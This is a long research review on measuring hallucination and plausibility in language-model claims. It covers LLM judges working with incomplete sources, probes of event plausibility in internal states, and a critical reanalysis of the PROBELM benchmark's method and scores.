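| Refuted claims | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Refuted and unsupported claims | 4 of 10 | 40% |
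| Refuted claims, with unsupported ones left out of the total | 1 of 7 | 14% |

If the checker's seven firm verdicts are right, between 10% and 40% of the claims are false. The rate is 10% if all three unsettled claims are true and 40% if all three are false. A tester can't narrow this range using the source alone, and reporting only one of the two rates hides how wide it is.

A biography with six supported claims and four refuted ones would also have a 40% rate, though it is clearly worse than this one. The measure also rewards leaving out obscure details. If the model dropped the three unsettled claims, its rate would fall from 40% to 14%, even if all three were true. Counting only refuted claims would instead reward invention, since a model could lower its error rate by adding many made-up claims too obscure for any source to contradict.

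In practice the range can be much wider. For articles by GPT-5-mini on a random sample of subjects that Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unsettled. The error rate is 1.2% if only refuted claims count as errors, and nearly 32% if unsettled claims count too.

A better source can narrow the range. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, reports results for an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. With Wikipedia as the source, the checker supported four of the article's ten claims, refuted none and left six unsettled. With the selected web domains, it supported five of those six. Under a two-verdict rule that counts every unsupported claim as an error, the error rate would have fallen from 60% to 10% without any change to the article.

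This example does not show that unsettled claims are mostly true. The project's program started from one subject and followed links from article to article, reaching increasingly obscure subjects. Between one step and six steps from the start, the unsettled share of GPT-5-mini's claims rose from 4.0% to 43.0%, while the refuted share fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false claims about remote subjects, but that the evidence does not cover what it has learned about them. Their figures do not establish this, because sources are also least likely to contradict falsehoods about obscure subjects. Their abstract more carefully describes the unsettled claims as either little-known facts or plausible hallucinations, and adds that the evidence is not enough to determine which.

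### Judges with an incomplete source

A language model usually judges the claims. A third label helps only if the judge uses it correctly, and judges sometimes treat missing evidence as support. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. The models labelled a claim as supported in 4.3% of cases where the decision contradicted it and in 15.4% of cases where the decision did not mention it.

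A gap in a reference record can also mislead a judge that would otherwise have noticed an error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on internet standards, which newer documents often replace. The judges had to catch answers that cited a replaced document. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, and in some conditions also a line from a register of replacements. For 24 of the errors, Shah and colleagues had deleted the record of the replacement, so the register listed the old document as still in force.

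Given only the documents, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors. When it was also given the incomplete register, it caught one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. Changing the line to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help. When warned that the register was incomplete, the three models caught most of the errors it had made them miss, but they also went back to raising false alarms about documents still in force. The judges behaved as if they had made the closed-world assumption about the register, which in this case led them to accept false claims rather than reject true ones.

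Judges can also ignore a source and rely on what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the grading accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. These references were false, but a correct reference that is newer than a judge's training data can conflict with what the judge learned in the same way. An older judge might then reject an up-to-date answer even when the reference supports it.

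### Judges without a source

Some judges have no source, or may go beyond the one they have. The judge in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares claims with the supplied context and with general knowledge. *EAVer* skips the search for a group of claims if its model has high confidence in all of them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) includes a "blind" judge with no reference, which is instructed to be suspicious of specific details and of confidence about obscure topics. Those are reasonable warning signs of invention, but a correct statement of a little-known fact, such as a village mayor's name, can also be specific and confident.

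Such judges seem to mark a modest share of well-documented facts as errors. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) had models judge true sentences and versions with one detail changed, such as a birthplace moved from Scotland to Ireland. The reported scores imply that GPT-4 Turbo, when it reasoned step by step, flagged about 10% of the true sentences and missed about 42% of the false ones.

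A model that judges claims from memory is less accurate on obscure subjects. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini with and without retrieved evidence, on a scale where 100 means that it separated true from false claims perfectly. The model scored 96 from memory and 95 with evidence on a set of claims about cities, but 63 from memory and 78 with evidence on little-known facts. These scores combine two kinds of mistake, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, so they do not measure how many true claims the model rejected.

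Recent facts pose the same problem, since a judge's training data also have a cutoff. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that a judge might prefer an answer based on outdated health guidelines to one based on the current version, but it does not measure this. The nearest measurement is in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026). Zhang and Stadie gave models genuine news passages from after the models' training cutoffs, with nothing to check them against, and asked whether each was fabricated. They had first asked the models about 20 dated events of 2026, and every answer was "unknown". Overall, the models called 46% of the genuine passages fabricated, with rates from 20% to 68% across four models.

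That rate is high enough to make a verdict of "fabricated" nearly useless for recent news, but it may not carry over to atomic claims. The passages were about 220 words long, so one surprising detail could be enough for a "fabricated" verdict on the whole passage. Asking whether text is fabricated may also prompt more suspicion than asking for a check of a single fact.

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) did test single claims, and its results point in the opposite direction from Zhang and Stadie's. Models from 2024 judged 1,337 claims from news stories written by models. Without sources, the judges did better on true claims than on false ones, although they were weaker on local news and changing facts and often gave no verdict. The true claims included lasting background facts, such as that Massachusetts borders New Hampshire, which may explain some of the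 difference from Zhang and Stadie's result. With search results, the judges gave more verdicts, both right and wrong, and GPT-4 still guessed when the search found nothing.

No one seems to have published how often a judge without sources rejects individual claims that are true but recent or obscure. To measure this, a tester could take claims that became true after the judge's training cutoff, mix them with false claims of the same form, and let the judge answer "unknown". The rate would be the share of true claims that the judge called false.

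## What it means for an unconfirmed statement to be plausible

Most people would call "Marcelo is Spanish" more plausible than "Marcelo is Chinese", even if an encyclopedia from 25 July 2011 doesn't confirm or refute either statement. Researchers use "plausible" for several different properties.

### Four meanings of "plausible"

"Plausible" can mean that a statement *sounds right*, so that nothing in it makes a reader suspicious. It can mean that the statement is *expected text* for a language model, with a low perplexity. It can mean that the statement is *possible*, because neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. It can also mean that the statement is *well supported*, because what people already know makes it likely to be true.

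These properties often go together, but the table has a counterexample for each pair.

| Statement | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| There is a largest prime number | Sounds right (to a non-mathematician) | Possible |
| Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop, has a unique collection of novels | Sounds right | Well supported |
| The car was given a parking ticket by the brake | Expected text, compared with "by the explorer" | Sounds right |
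| The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing dragon | Expected text | Possible |
| Of Spain will Marcelo ere long a citizen be | Well supported | Expected text |
| Marcelo is Chinese | Possible | Well supported |

The parking ticket example comes from *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), which found that language models often assign a higher probability to such impossible events than to unusual but possible ones. A brake cannot issue a ticket, but the word "brake" is associated with "car". The dragon example, from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), shows that a word can be easy to predict even when it makes the event impossible. The sentence about Spanish citizenship is supported by the same evidence as "Marcelo will soon be Spanish", but hardly anyone would word it that way.

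Researchers have used text probability to estimate how plausible events are. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes this approach as the state of the art. It also points out that plausible events include every event on record and many that are not.

### A warning and a recommendation

Writers on hallucination use "plausible" to warn that a hallucination can sound right, which leaves the reader no reason to check it. Good grammar and a confident tone make a statement sound more believable without making it more likely to be true. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found disinformation by OpenAI's GPT-3 more compelling than disinformation by human writers.

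In writing about discovery, "plausible" is praise and means well supported. A biologist may have thousands of untested hypotheses and enough money for ten experiments. She wants to learn something new, so confirmed statements don't help her, and a hypothesis that is merely possible isn't worth the money to test. Yuan and colleagues have this use in mind when they propose testing whether models can identify statements that are likely but not yet known.

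An unconfirmed statement can be both useful and misleading. For example, a well-supported but untested claim that a compound blocks a protein is a promising hypothesis, but it misleads a reader who takes it for an experimental result.

### Probability given a body of knowledge

Support can be written as a probability,

P(S | K)

where S is a statement and K is a body of knowledge. This is the probability that S is true if K is all one has to go on. It differs from the probability that a language model gives to a string of words. "Marcelo is Spanish" and "Marcelo holds Spanish citizenship" can have quite different perplexities, but P(S | K) is the same for both.

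Let S be "Marcelo will be a Spanish citizen by the end of 2011", and let K be what a well-informed person knew on 25 July. Let E mean that his four years in Spain are long enough for him to apply. Leaving aside marriage and other special routes, he cannot become Spanish unless E holds, so

P(S | K) = P(E | K) × P(S | E, K)

K includes the rule that Brazilians may apply after two years, so P(E | K) is 1. Suppose a player in his position who may apply has a 40% chance of becoming Spanish by the end of the year. Then P(S | K) is 0.4. (This figure and the next are invented.)

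If K doesn't include the two-year rule, someone who has no idea how long Spain makes applicants wait might give a 25% chance that four years is enough, and P(S | K) falls to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Partial knowledge can lead to a worse estimate than no knowledge. Someone who knew that Spain requires ten years of residence from most foreigners, but didn't know about the exception for Brazilians, would put P(S | K) close to zero. P(S | K) differs across the three cases even though Marcelo's legal position is the same in all of them.

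Removing knowledge can also make a statement more plausible. "Marcelo will become Chinese" would seem a little less far-fetched to someone who didn't know that China bans dual citizenship. Someone who didn't know that he played in Spain might think him no more likely to become a Spanish citizen than a Portuguese one.

Extra detail can never raise the probability. For any further statement T,

P(S and T | K) ≤ P(S | K)

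so "Marcelo will become Spanish and open a restaurant in Madrid" is at most as probable as its first half. To a reader, though, the longer story may well sound more convincing. Nor does plausibility pass automatically from a group to its members. In an example from *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, it is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does.

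Someone has to choose the numbers that go into the formula, and two careful people with the same knowledge could disagree about the 40%. Someone also has to decide what K contains, just as a tester has to choose a reference source. Everyday words for probability are a poor substitute for numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examined what numerical probabilities language models attach to these words. The models gave nearly identical probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but differed most on "possible".

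### Tests of everyday plausibility

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) is a set of 1,000 handwritten items from 2011. Each item gives a premise and two possible causes or effects, and the task is to choose the more plausible one. After "I tipped the bottle", the better choice is that the liquid poured out, not that it froze. The answer does not depend on who tipped the bottle or when. Yuan and colleagues note that Google's PaLM models, after extra training, already scored almost perfectly on COPA.

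Choosing between two alternatives shows which is more plausible but not how plausible either one is. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) therefore split 105 COPA items into 210 single inferences. For example, a participant read that a drought had occurred, saw either "The crops perished" or "The water became contaminated", but not both, and rated how likely it was from 0 to 100. Each inference was rated by 25 to 30 people. A new group later rated 30 of the inferences, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages.

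Eight models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated the same inferences. They agreed well with people about very likely and very unlikely outcomes but rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. GPT-5 showed this tendency least. Many unconfirmed statements belong in the middle, so this tendency could affect how models rate them. But COPA's scenarios are imaginary, so there are no outcomes to check and no way to tell whether the people or the models gave better estimates.

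### From improbable to inconceivable

Hu and colleagues tested finer distinctions near the bottom of the scale. They wrote 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", and completed each with four endings, one from each of four categories. *Probable* events are commonplace, and *improbable* ones are unusual but physically possible. *Impossible* events break a law of nature. *Inconceivable* ones make no literal sense in any world, usually because the sentence uses an abstract idea where it needs a physical thing.

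In one experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into the four categories, with the inconceivable category labeled "nonsense". In another experiment, 50 people rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

| Category | Example | Answers matching the researchers' category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow | 55% | 45.6 |
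| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. People called 36% of the improbable events probable, which is understandable because those events included baking a cake in an air fryer. They also called 24% of the impossible events nonsense. Their likelihood ratings did not differ between impossible and inconceivable events, so people must tell these apart by something other than how likely they seem.

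For the language models, Hu and colleagues measured surprisal, which for an ending c after an opening p is

surprisal(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

They averaged surprisal over the tokens of the ending, which gives the logarithm of the ending's perplexity. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and two of Meta's Llama 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In all five, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. The differences remained after they corrected for how common each ending was in ordinary text. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which exact phrases occur.

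These are averages, and individual phrases overlapped. The models' surprisal also varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, even though people rated nearly all of them close to zero. So a difference in surprisal does not necessarily reflect a difference in how likely the events are.

### Where text probability fails

In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kauf and colleagues (2023) found that models distinguish possible from impossible events better than they distinguish likely from unlikely ones. Michaelov and colleagues suspected that even the first distinction depended on word association, because words that describe possible events are usually related to the rest of the sentence. They therefore compared sentences in which the words describing the impossible event were more closely related to the context than those describing the possible one.

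One of their openings is "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". Given the endings "doctor" and "stamp", a model can choose correctly just from the association between doctors and disease. The hard comparison is between "guest", which is possible but unrelated to disease, and "medication", which is related but cannot discover anything. On 154 English pairs, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave the possible sentence a higher probability every time in the easy comparison, but only 31% of the time in the hard one. Across all the models, scores on the hard comparison ranged from 17% to 43%, where guessing would give 50%.

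Larger models did no better. In one family of ten, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, no model performed above chance at any stage of training. Michaelov and colleagues tested only models without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and none had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading systems. It does show that low perplexity can reflect how closely a statement's words are associated rather than whether what it describes is possible.

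### Reading the categories from internal states

A model may have learned a distinction that its word probabilities obscure. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the four categories in the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a sentence. They studied eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

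To separate probable from impossible events, they gave a model pairs of sentences such as "Someone cooled a drink with ice" and "Someone cooled a drink with fire". They recorded the internal state at the end of each sentence, r₊ for the probable one and r₋ for the impossible one, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

The result is a direction, v, in the space of internal states. For a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's state by v, number by number, and added up the products. They counted the sentence with the higher total as the probable one. They repeated this for every pair of categories, using the phrases from *Shades of Zero* to find the directions and three other collections to test them.

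In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. Results for smaller models were mixed. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a news release about the study, the directions separated even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy. They also worked on the kind of hard comparison that Michaelov and colleagues had used, where sentence probability was systematically wrong. (Lepori and colleagues class those "impossible" sentences as inconceivable, since they give an object a role that only a living being can fill.)

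This test is easier than judging a statement on its own, because each pair is known to contain one sentence from each category. But Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what share of people would call a single event possible. The table compares predictions for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Someone is about to... | People answering "possible" | Predicted from internal states | Predicted from sentence probability |
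|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguished these events, while the internal states matched people's answers much more closely. But people are sometimes wrong, and a model would have to reproduce their mistakes to get a perfect score on this measure. For example, almost half the participants said that staying awake for five days is impossible, although the American student Randy Gardner stayed awake for eleven in the 1960s.

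The directions also affected the text models generated. Without intervention, a small Gemma model completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with endings such as "screwdriver". When Lepori and colleagues shifted its internal state towards the inconceivable, "smile" appeared among the endings. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Later results

Later studies give partial support. Lee tested the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 85 statements built around philosophical puzzles such as square circles. A simple classifier that used the model's internal states separated coherent from incoherent statements with 79% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The model's own answers were less accurate. Given four labels to choose from, it labeled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxical, including about half of the coherent ones. The study is small, and all its coherent statements were written as controls,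 so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between them and the puzzles.

A direction that separates plausible from implausible sentences may also carry other information. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compared the plausibility direction with the direction for logical validity. Validity concerns only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so a valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. In two Qwen models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

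*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested whether language models use plausibility to interpret ambiguous phrases. In "the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", either person could be on the balcony, and readers often choose the reading that makes more sense. The study used Turkish phrases of this kind. Changing which reading was more plausible shifted native speakers' choices by 38.9 percentage points. The word probabilities of three language models shifted by smaller amounts and less consistently, and in one model they shifted in the wrong direction.

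Newer models still have trouble near the boundary. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had models write and judge sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, someone catches a football with their hands on a football pitch. From most to least plausible, that person is a goalkeeper, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But on sentences just below the boundary, like the one about the hockey player, the best model matched the intended category only 57% of the time. People also disagreed most about these sentences, so part of the difficulty lies in the categories themselves.

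### Statements about particular people

These experiments show that a model trained only on text can learn a good deal about which everyday events can happen, and that its perplexities can understate what it has learned. This is relevant to tests such as *PROBELM* that rank unconfirmed facts by perplexity.

These results show much less about Marcelo. "Marcelo is Spanish" and "Marcelo is Chinese" both describe possible situations, so separating the impossible from the improbable does not help to rank them. Ranking them requires separating the likely from the unlikely, which Kauf and colleagues had found harder for models. Hu and colleagues did find a clear difference between probable and improbable events, and they suggest that their items were easier because they depended on physical knowledge. The items Kauf and colleagues used included social roles, such as whether a nanny tutored a boy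 or the boy tutored the nanny. Citizenship depends on law and personal circumstances, so it is closer to the nanny example than to the iced drink example.

The everyday items also draw on knowledge that nearly every adult has and that rarely changes, whereas a judgment about Marcelo requires several specific facts, some of them obscure, and can change suddenly. A model could rank "Spanish" first without combining any of those facts, because his name often appears in text near the names of Spanish clubs and cities. Michaelov and colleagues showed that such associations can strongly affect word probabilities.

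None of these studies removed a piece of knowledge to see whether a model's judgment changed. A researcher could test this with an invented player and an invented country, so that the training data couldn't reveal the answer. Two versions of the documents would be identical except that one would give a two-year residence rule and the other a ten-year rule. A model that used the evidence should rate the new citizenship as much less plausible under the ten-year rule, while a model that relied on association would rank the player's possible nationalities in much the same way under both.

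## A benchmark that ranks facts the models had not seen

Yuan and colleagues built *PROBELM* from changes to Wikidata, a database that volunteers add to and correct every day. They took facts that entered the database after a model's training data ended, put each one among ten alternatives meant to be less plausible, and checked whether the model gave the real fact the lowest perplexity. A model that does this well can distinguish a likely unknown fact from unlikely ones, which a checker that gives every unsettled claim the same label cannot do.

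### From a database edit to a test item

Wikidata stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marcelo, country of citizenship, Spain". Yuan and colleagues compared two copies of the database from about a month apart and collected the edits. For GPT-2, whose training data ended in December 2017, they used copies from that month and January 2018.

Many edits only fix a spelling or add a catalogue number and record nothing new in the world. Yuan and colleagues therefore listed 71 relations that they took to represent events, such as "position held", "head coach", "convicted of" and "place of death", and dropped edits to all others. They also removed vague questions by hand. For example, the Marcelo entry could lead to "Which citizenship does Marcelo have?" or "Who else is a Spanish citizen?", and they preferred the first because it is more specific.

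The alternatives keep the relation and change the object. An algorithm in the paper's appendix finds them in three steps:

1. Find other entities of the same kind as the subject, called its siblings.
2. Collect every object that Wikidata links to a sibling by the same relation.
3. Count how often each object occurs and sort the objects from most to least common.

It then holds the object fixed and looks for alternative subjects in the same way, which suits questions such as who directed a film. Yuan and colleagues use these counts to measure plausibility, so they treat an object that is rare among the siblings as less plausible.

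The main text describes a finer method, which counts how often "Brazilian" and "Spanish" occur together as citizenships of one person. "Chinese" should get a low count for Marcelo because China doesn't allow dual citizenship. The printed algorithm instead counts how common a citizenship is among the siblings, whether or not they are Brazilian, so a common citizenship can rank high even if few Brazilians hold it. It also finds siblings through the relation "subclass of", which Wikidata uses for classes and not for individual people. As printed, the algorithm would find no siblings for Marcelo, so Yuan and colleagues probably ran a different version.

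They filtered the options with a tool that counts how many characters differ, so that two spellings of one name wouldn't compete. This count is only a rough guide to meaning. "Niger" and "Nigeria" differ by two letters but are different countries, while "Holland" and "the Netherlands" are spelled very differently but are often used for the same country.

Finally, they wrote three sentence templates for each relation, 213 in all. A few are wrong. Wikidata's relation "student" links a teacher to a notable pupil, but the template reads "is a student at", which would produce "Socrates is a student at Plato". A model could still rank the options for that item, since all of them would be equally garbled, but the ranking would be a poor measure of plausibility.

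### One item from start to score

Marcelo's change of citizenship in July 2011 shows how the scoring works, though it could not have been a real item because Wikidata opened in October 2012. Suppose the later copy of the database adds Spain as his country of citizenship, and the algorithm supplies ten alternative countries, including Portugal, Italy, Ireland and China.

The benchmark presents each of the eleven options to the model in three forms: a plain statement ("Marcelo's country of citizenship is Spain"), a fill-in-the-blank prompt followed by the answer "Spain", and a question ("What is Marcelo's country of citizenship?") followed by the same answer. The model does not write anything. For each form, a program computes the perplexity of all eleven versions and sorts them from lowest to highest.

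Yuan and colleagues score each ranking in three ways. *Accuracy* is the share of items for which the true change comes first. With eleven options, a random order puts it first 9.1% of the time.

*Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) also gives partial credit for a near miss. For N items, where rᵢ is the position of the true change in item i,

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. A random order scores (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11)/11 on average, or about 27.5%.

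*Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) gives every option a grade for how plausible it is, and rewards a ranking for putting high grades near the top. If gᵢ is the grade of the option in position i,

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

and NDCG is this sum divided by the largest sum that any order could achieve. In the simplest version only the true change has a grade above zero, and NDCG is 1/log₂(r + 1). The table uses that version for an imaginary model that puts Spain third, first and second.

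| Form | Position of Spain | Accuracy | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Text completion | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The *plausibility score* is the average of all nine numbers, here 0.55, or 55%. The benchmark's headline figures are this score averaged over all items.

Yuan and colleagues say that their NDCG uses graded plausibility, but they don't give the grades in their description, so its chance level is uncertain. A random order would probably get a plausibility score somewhere in the twenties. NDCG also adds hardly any information to MRR, since they report a correlation of 0.998 between the two.

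### Scores of ten models trained on data from before 2024

Yuan and colleagues tested ten models from five families, choosing models whose developers had disclosed the date of the Wikipedia copy used in training. All are small and old by 2026 standards. In the table, the number after each model's name is its parameter count, in millions (M) or billions (B). The last column comes from the paper's appendix and gives results for all ten models on the same items.

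| Model | Training data up to | Main test: changes from | Plausibility score | Score on the Nov–Dec 2023 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Mar 2020 | Oct–Nov 2020 | 58.47 | 52.46 |
| OLMo-7B | Mar 2023 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 52.51 | 52.51 |
| GPT-2-1.5B | Dec 2017 | Dec 2017–Jan 2018 | 45.51 | 44.84 |
| OLMo-1B | Mar 2023 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 45.07 | 45.07 |
| Pythia-160M | Mar 2020 | Oct–Nov 2020 | 42.45 | 36.34 |
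| LLaMA-7B | Aug 2022 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 40.74 | 40.77 |
| GPT-2-124M | Dec 2017 | Dec 2017–Jan 2018 | 39.02 | 35.06 |
| BLOOM-7B | Dec 2021 | Dec 2021–Jan 2022 | 36.22 | 35.37 |
| Pythia-14M | Mar 2020 | Oct–Nov 2020 | 35.90 | 28.89 |
| BLOOM-560M | Dec 2021 | Dec 2021–Jan 2022 | 30.63 | 32.07 |

The paper's main results give BLOOM-7B a score of 40.74, the same as LLaMA-7B's. This looks like a misprint, because BLOOM-7B's nine component scores average 36.22, which is also its score in the appendix.

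Pythia-2.8B had the highest accuracy, putting the true change first 53.4% of the time on questions. BLOOM-560M had the lowest, at 8.8% on text completions, slightly below chance. The form of the prompt sometimes made a large difference. OLMo-1B's accuracy was 22.1% on text completions and 42.2% on questions about the same facts. Models that did well on one form still tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.90.

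Larger models scored higher within every family, but size predicted scores poorly across families. Yuan and colleagues stress that Pythia-2.8B beat all three 7B models by about six points or more, which they take as evidence that a model's design and training matter at least as much as its size.

But Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B were tested on different items in that comparison. On the shared items from 2023, both score about 52.5, and on the shared items from 2020 they are less than half a point apart. Pythia's lead therefore comes almost entirely from the easier 2020 set. It is still interesting that a model with fewer than half the parameters and three years less training data scored about the same as OLMo-7B on the shared items.

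Small differences in accuracy between models mean little. The paper reports 5,280 scenarios in the 2023 set, or 480 items if that figure includes the alternatives. With 480 items, an accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way.

### Time gaps and the "occupation" items

Yuan and colleagues report that models did worse as the gap between the end of their training data and the date of the test items grew. They conclude that up-to-date knowledge helps a model judge plausibility. Their appendix gives every model's score on every set, and the largest model of each family shows the decline they report.

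| Model | Training data up to | Oct–Nov 2020 items | Dec 2021–Jan 2022 items | Nov–Dec 2023 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-1.5B | Dec 2017 | 52.4 | 46.7 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Mar 2020 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| BLOOM-7B | Dec 2021 | 47.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | Aug 2022 | 47.1 | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| OLMo-7B | Mar 2023 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 52.5 |

Scores fall from left to right, apart from LLaMA-7B's small rise. But OLMo-7B's score dropped 3.4 points between 2020 and the turn of 2022, even though its training data cover both periods. The training cutoff cannot explain that drop, so the later items were probably harder for all the models.

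A fairer test is whether a model's score drops more than the others' when the items pass its own training cutoff. BLOOM-7B lost 10.8 points between the 2020 items, which fall within its training period, and the next set, which begins where its training data end. The smaller BLOOM model lost 10.3, and no other model lost more than six. LLaMA-7B also had the largest drop of any model between the two sets on either side of its cutoff. The OLMo models have their cutoff between the same two sets, but their scores did not drop unusually far. This is some evidence that models did better on facts recorded before their training data ended, though that would be an advantage in recall rather than in judging plausibility.

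Once the items were past the cutoff, how far past made little visible difference. BLOOM-7B lost less than one point between items from just after its cutoff and items from two years later, and BLOOM-560M gained 1.4 points.

On questions, OLMo-7B ranked the recorded fact first for 50% of the 2020 items and 46% of those from the turn of 2022, all of which entered Wikidata more than a year before its training data ended. It did so for 45% of the 2023 items, which entered Wikidata after that cutoff. If OLMo-7B had learned the older facts and its perplexities reflected this, it should have done far better on them. It may never have learned most of these obscure facts, or its perplexities may not have reflected what it knew. Either way, the benchmark barely distinguishes facts recorded before the cutoff from those recorded after it for this model.

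The mix of relations in a set can noticeably change a model's score. Nine of the ten models scored lower on the set from December 2017 and January 2018 than on the 2020 set. Yuan and colleagues traced this to the relation "occupation", which accounts for 14.3% of the scenarios in the earlier set and less than 0.5% in every other set. Without those scenarios, Pythia-160M rose from 39.69 to 42.73 and GPT-2-1.5B from 45.51 to 50.16. The GPT-2 models took their main test on the earlier set, so their scores on that test are lower than they would have been with a more typical mix of relations.

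They do not say why occupations are hard. One reason may be that many people have several. If the database adds "editor" to the entry for a journalist, "writer" is an equally good guess and may well be true, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

### Plausibility and factual accuracy as separate abilities

The conclusion that Yuan and colleagues emphasise most is that judging plausibility and knowing facts are different abilities. They compare their scores with those on TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

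1. *PROBELM* measures how well a model judges plausibility.
2. TruthfulQA measures how factually accurate a model is.
3. If these were one ability, the two tests would put models in similar orders.
4. They put the ten models in very different orders. Pythia-14M came first on TruthfulQA and ninth on *PROBELM*.
5. So judging plausibility requires abilities that factual accuracy does not.

Step 2 fails for models this small. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with the same misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. In the version used here, a model scores well if it gives the true answers a large share of the probability it assigns to all the answers offered. A model must learn a misconception before it can favor it. A model that has learned almost nothing assigns probability without regard to truth or popular belief, so it can beat a larger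 model that has learned what people commonly write.

Pythia-14M appears to be such a model. It scored 53.0% on COPA and 50.4% on WinoGrande (a test of what a pronoun refers to), where guessing between two options gives 50%. It scored 26.1% on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and 21.3% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Since it did no better than chance on school science, its 50.4% on TruthfulQA more likely means that it had not learned the misconceptions than that it was the most factually accurate of the ten models.

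The paper gives scores on all these benchmarks but does not correlate them with its own. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that two tests put the ten models in the same order and −1 means that they put them in opposite orders. All the figures were calculated for this report from the published scores, with BLOOM-7B's corrected.

| Benchmark | Correlation with main *PROBELM* scores | Correlation with scores on the shared 2023 items |
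|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −0.61 | −0.79 |
| ARC | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| HellaSwag | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| WinoGrande | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| COPA | 0.72 | 0.88 |

With the misprinted score for BLOOM-7B, the correlations with ARC and HellaSwag in the middle column would be about 0.5.

TruthfulQA is the outlier. By the same calculation, its correlations with ARC (−0.79) and HellaSwag (−0.92) are at least as strongly negative as its correlation with *PROBELM*. If the argument worked, it would also show that factual accuracy is separate from knowledge of school science. ARC is the better measure of factual knowledge here, and models that did better on it also tended to do better on *PROBELM*, especially when all ten were tested on the same items.

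Ten models are too few to establish much. With a sample that small, a rank correlation usually has to reach about 0.65, positive or negative, to be considered statistically significant. Models from the same family also share most of their design and training data, so the ten are not independent cases.

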